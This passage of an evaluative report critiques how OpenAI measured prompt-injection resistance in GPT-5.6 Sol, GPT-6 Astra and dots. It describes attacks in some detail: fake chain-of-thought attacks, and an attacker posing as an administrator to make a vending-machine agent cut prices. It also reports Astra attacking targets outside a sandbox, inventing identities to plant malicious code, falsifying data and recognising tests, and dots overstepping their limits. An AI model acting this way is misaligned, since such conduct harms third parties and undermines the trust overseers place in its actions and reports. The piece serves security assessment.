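5. The program updates both models, so each faces a stronger opponent in later rounds.

Early in training, GPT-Red wrote crude commands to ignore previous instructions. Later it learned to imitate the defender's private reasoning, so that the defender treats the attacker's plan as its own. These "fake chain-of-thought" attacks worked more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against Sol.

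OpenAI also tested GPT-Red on scenarios from the 2025 public contest that CAISI analysed. According to *GPT‑Red* (2026), OpenAI's post introducing the attacker, GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of them, compared with 13% for human red teamers. Some of that advantage comes from being able to test draft attacks. GPT-5.5, which lacked GPT-Red's training, roughly matched people when it wrote a single attack and did much better when it could query the defender. Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red is not better than people in every respect, since people may think of kinds of attack it would not.

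Attacks that GPT-Red developed in a simulation also worked on a live AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red posed as a trusted administrator and got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents. It also got the agent to order an item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order.

### What the 3.77% counts

OpenAI calculated the 3.77% by dividing the number of successful attacks by the number of times GPT-Red queried the defender, so it's hard to know how many scenarios GPT-Red could beat. The rate would be about the same if GPT-Red succeeded once in about 27 tries in every scenario, or if it succeeded on every try in one scenario out of 27 and never in the others. A patient attacker would do far better in the first case, and OpenAI doesn't publish the figures needed to distinguish the two.

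OpenAI also used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, so the model was later tested with an attacker it had been trained against. Wallace and colleagues recognised this problem and kept some material out of training, including the strongest half of one set of attacks and all the agentic coding tasks. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in these held-out tests. In the worst case nearly half the attacks succeeded, though many had been included because they had worked before. The same model resisted every attack from the 2025 contest, after a person corrected one grading error. The success rate for indirect injections ranges from zero to almost 50% depending on the attacks, and 3.77% is one result within that range.

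The test left out the safeguards around the model, so it probably overstates how often the same attacks would work on a finished product. But GPT-Red could place only one message per attack, and Wallace and colleagues report that it had less training on attacks using images or several turns of conversation. TechRepublic sensibly warned readers not to treat the percentages as the probability of a breach, and called for independent tests.

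In August OpenAI put updated versions of Sol and Luna into ChatGPT but kept the July versions in the coding agent Codex and in ChatGPT Work. OpenAI added the GPT-Red results to the July card, so those results presumably apply to the versions that still ran the agents. Readers could not tell this from the name "GPT-5.6 Sol" alone.

### GPT-6 Astra's two injection results

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. It was the company's first model to reach the Critical level for hacking, meaning it can, with the right tools, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of GPT-Red's indirect attacks, up from 96.23% for Sol. It also gives results from Gray Swan, which ran the public contest.

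| | OpenAI's internal test | Gray Swan's benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Written by GPT-Red, which adapts to the model | 1,810 selected attacks from contests in early 2026 |
| What the rate counts | Successes per query | At least one success in 15 attempts at a scenario |
| Safeguards outside the model | Not stated | On ("safeguards-enabled checkpoint") |
| Attack success, GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 27.0% |
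| Attack success, GPT-6 Astra | 0.21% | 8.5% |

Much of the gap between 0.21% and 8.5% comes from the number of tries. If each try succeeds 0.21% of the time and tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in 15 tries is 1 − 0.9979^15, or about 3%, still well below 8.5%. The same calculation gives 44% for Sol, well above Gray Swan's 27%.

Differences in difficulty between scenarios can only lower the measured rate, so they could explain Sol's lower rate, as in CAISI's hijacking tests, but not Astra's higher one. For attackers to succeed in 8.5% of scenarios within 15 independent tries, their success rate on a single try must be at least 0.6%, almost three times OpenAI's internal rate. Gray Swan's attacks or scenarios were therefore harder for Astra than GPT-Red's, even though Gray Swan tested it with safeguards on.

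Training is a likely reason. OpenAI trained Astra against an automated attacker, as it had with GPT-5.6, and then used GPT-Red for the internal test. Converted to 15 tries, the internal results imply that attacks were about 14 times less likely to succeed against Astra than against Sol. The improvement on Gray Swan's attacks was about threefold. Both improvements are real, but the smaller one is probably the better guide to how Astra would do against an attacker it had not trained against. OpenAI took half the prompts for its jailbreak tests from an attacker it had kept out of training, but it doesn't mention doing this for prompt injection.

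The two tests can't be compared directly because their scenarios, safeguards and counting methods differ. Gray Swan's attacks were also selected for success. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) says the benchmark was built from the 2025 contest by sampling up to nine successful attacks for each pairing of model and scenario. Every attack had therefore already beaten some model, which makes the set harder than a random sample. The contestants could also see the conversation before their injection and knew exactly which action the agent had to take, while a real attacker would often have to guess.

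Other features made the benchmark easier for the models. In the 2025 contest, an attack generally counted only if the agent also concealed it in its final answer to the user. If the 2026 contests had the same rule, the 8.5% leaves out damaging attacks that the user could have noticed afterwards. The attacks were also fixed, so none adapted to Astra.

An outside company's test isn't automatically neutral between developers either. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from another developer, describes tests with Shade, the automated attacker that Gray Swan also supplied to Anthropic. The report warns that comparisons between models need caution because Gray Swan trained the attacker against Claude models. An attacker that has learned Claude's weaknesses may miss those of a different model and make that model look safer.

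### Outside testers of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI again had four private red-teaming organisations look for jailbreaks, using a testing interface that showed which layer of the safeguards had blocked a request. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required an attack to get past its policies and took account of how much of the model's ability remained. The safeguards chapter doesn't name the organisations or give the number of testers, attempts or hours. It also omits the start date and approximate length of the testing, both of which OpenAI had published for GPT-5.6. Readers therefore can't tell how much the four teams' lack of success proves.

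OpenAI's own automated search found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits. OpenAI fixed them and was still testing the fixes. One part of the search used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, but that counts only computing by the model under attack, so it can't be compared with the 700,000 for GPT-5.6. GPU-hours are also a poor measure of results because, as OpenAI points out, a better attacker needs fewer of them.

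SecureBio, which had tested ChatGPT agent's biological capabilities, measured how Astra's safeguards handled a set of biology requests. The safeguarded model refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, compared with 66.2% for Sol, and allowed 95.3% of harmless ones, down from 99%. These figures are easier to use than a report of no qualifying jailbreaks because they show how often the safeguards failed and how often they blocked legitimate requests.

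The safeguards chapter doesn't mention UK AISI, whose jailbreaks had been the most important outside finding for GPT-5.6. The institute appears in the alignment chapter, which covers whether the model stays within the limits people set. It gave Astra difficult simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs where the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise. In some runs it invented identities to get malicious code into open-source projects. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs.

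On 28 September UK AISI reported that Astra did this more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI had written in the card that Astra was better aligned than Sol, based on its own evaluations and simulations of how its staff use the model. Both findings may be correct, because a model can improve on most tasks and get worse in one kind of situation. UK AISI also noted that Astra often considered whether the challenges were simulated, and it wasn't clear how far that affected its actions. Still, a buyer who read only the card's overview would have missed an exception that matters for an agent with a computer and a browser.

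Apollo Research, which looks for deception in AI models, gave the clearest account of its time and access. It tested a near-final version over three days and could read the model's reasoning on two of those days. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task. But Apollo wrote that these low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because Apollo had so little time and the model so often recognised that it was being tested. On 9 September OpenAI added a similar warning to its own alignment results, stating that finding no failures in its tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

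### The automated attacks on dots

OpenAI launched dots on 29 September and added an appendix about them to the Astra card. Each dot has its own cloud computer and browser, handles recurring work, and can follow up with the user through ChatGPT, text messages, email and Slack. It can also delegate work to subagents. A dot keeps reading new messages while nobody is watching, so an attacker has more chances to reach it than to reach an agent that stops after one task.

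OpenAI ran two automated tests of this risk, both using an internal version of GPT-Red to write malicious emails. The attacker had details of the task, the available tools and the rules on when a dot must ask for confirmation. In each of the first test's 100 runs, a dot received 500 emails, 166 of which were attacks. OpenAI recorded no successes among the 16,600 attack emails. In the second test, GPT-Red repeatedly revised a single email based on the dot's responses, and each new draft went to a dot with no memory of the earlier ones. OpenAI recorded no successes in 2,638 valid attempts across 100 of these chains of revisions.

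How much these zeros prove depends on what counts as one trial. By the 3/n rule, the 95% upper bounds are:

| Test | If each run or chain is one trial | If each email or attempt is an independent trial |
|---|---|---|
| 100 runs with 166 attack emails each | 3% of runs | 0.018% of emails |
| 100 chains, 2,638 attempts in all | 3% of chains | 0.11% of attempts |

The 3% bounds are the defensible ones because the attacks within a run can't be treated as independent. All 166 went to the same dot with the same task, and a dot that has spotted one malicious email may be more suspicious of the next. In a chain, each draft was based on the one before. If 2% of tasks left a dot open to almost any attack, there would be a 13% chance that none of the 100 runs included such a task, and sending more emails in each run wouldn't change that.

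Even the 3% bound holds only if the 100 runs were independent. OpenAI doesn't say how many different tasks or attack goals they covered. If the runs were repeats of ten tasks, they would be much weaker evidence about an eleventh. For the first test, 3% is also a bound on the chance that at least one of 166 attacks gets through, so the risk from any single email is presumably lower.

A bigger weakness is that OpenAI gives no result for the same attacks on an easier target, such as an older model or a dot without its confirmation rules. Without that comparison, readers can't tell whether dots resisted effective attacks or whether GPT-Red's emails were so weak that they would have failed against GPT-5.6 Sol too. Anthropic had addressed this problem in its browser tests by publishing attack success rates with and without safeguards. The comparison is more important here because OpenAI had already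 trained Astra to resist the kind of attacks GPT-Red writes.

### What the human testers found

Human red teamers had more success against dots than GPT-Red did. OpenAI says they came from internal and external teams, and describes them as highly technical and familiar with its systems. It doesn't say how many there were, how many hours they worked or how many attempts they made. OpenAI disclosed less about these testers than it did for Operator, whose card named the outside testers, even though dots can do more than Operator.

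The testers used made-up data in realistic workspaces and often posed as coworkers, online marketplaces or other automated agents. Dots resisted malicious attachments and hidden instructions, and "generally" did not send data to outside addresses. Every attempt to make a dot send data from an openai.com address to a gmail.com address failed. But the testers found weaknesses early on in how dots handled sensitive information and asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed the confirmation rules and repeated selected scenarios, including some in which the user had told the dot never to ask permission.

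OpenAI wrote that the changes mitigated these issues "in the scenarios we tested", which is an appropriately limited claim. It also disclosed that some known vulnerabilities remained, and that exploiting them typically took a lot of preparation and either a very permissive user request or advanced techniques across several surfaces. This helps explain why the automated tests found nothing, since GPT-Red could only send emails and could not have combined one with, say, a web page or a calendar invitation. The human results in the appendix are therefore more informative than the automated ones, although only the automated results include numbers.

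The surfaces OpenAI names in its testing also don't match the ones in the product.

| Part of the product | Attack testing described in the appendix |
|---|---|
| Email | Both automated tests, and human testers |
| Calendar, shopping and business workflows | Human testers, without counts |
| Browser | Human testers posing as marketplace websites; a simulated message board with planted instructions, which dots never engaged with |
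| Text messages | Not named |
| Slack | Not named |
| Subagents | Not named, though testers posed as other automated agents |

The testers may well have used Slack, since they impersonated coworkers and business workflows could include it, but readers can't confirm this. Text messages deserve a separate test because they give a dot less evidence of who sent them, with no company domain to check and often no earlier thread. Email tests also can't show whether an instruction that a subagent picks up from a web page looks trustworthy to the dot when it arrives in the subagent's report.

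OpenAI did check whether some of its safeguards carried over to the new harness. It ran Astra in both the dots and Codex harnesses and compared how often the safeguards against misuse blocked hacking requests. They blocked 92% of requests for exploit development and red teaming in both. For high-risk hacking, they blocked 87.5% in dots and 85% in Codex. This kind of evidence had been missing for Atlas. The appendix doesn't give the number of requests, but the last two figures would fit 35 and 34 out of 40, so the difference could be a single request. The check covered only harmful requests from users, so it doesn't show that defences against injection carry over equally well.

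Length of use may matter more than the harness. In a test with no attacker, OpenAI gave dots a series of related tasks in which the limits on what they could do often changed without the user saying so. The share of samples in which dots overstepped those limits rose from 8.6% with five tasks between the first and the last to 19.7% with ten. None of these cases was severe, and setting an explicit reasoning budget improved the results for the longer series. But that series had only twelve tasks, which an always-on agent could finish in a day.

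### The decision to launch dots

OpenAI concluded that "deployment is appropriate" while it continued to address the known vulnerabilities. Launching with known flaws can be reasonable, because nobody has built an agent that resists every injection. OpenAI also disclosed the remaining flaws in the appendix, though it could have avoided criticism by leaving them out. Whether this launch was reasonable depends on how hard those flaws are to exploit, and OpenAI gives three reasons for thinking they are hard to exploit.

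The need for a lot of preparation is a fair reason, at least against casual attackers. The need for permissive prompts or several surfaces is less reassuring. OpenAI sells dots as agents "built to handle everything", so many users will give them broad instructions and connect them to several services. The conditions that made an attack unusual in testing may therefore be common among customers.

OpenAI also says the attacks were often difficult to reproduce. This makes flaws harder to study and fix, but does little to protect users, because an attacker can try the same attack on many dots.

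The evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that OpenAI's attacker did not hijack dots by email in its tests and that the new confirmation rules fixed the problems OpenAI retested. OpenAI also launched dots across text messages, Slack and subagents, which required a judgement about surfaces for which it published no attack results. OpenAI says an internal safeguards report informed the decision and contains details unsuitable for publication. As with the missing figures for ChatGPT agent, it could have published the number and severity of the vulnerabilities still open on launch day without describing them.
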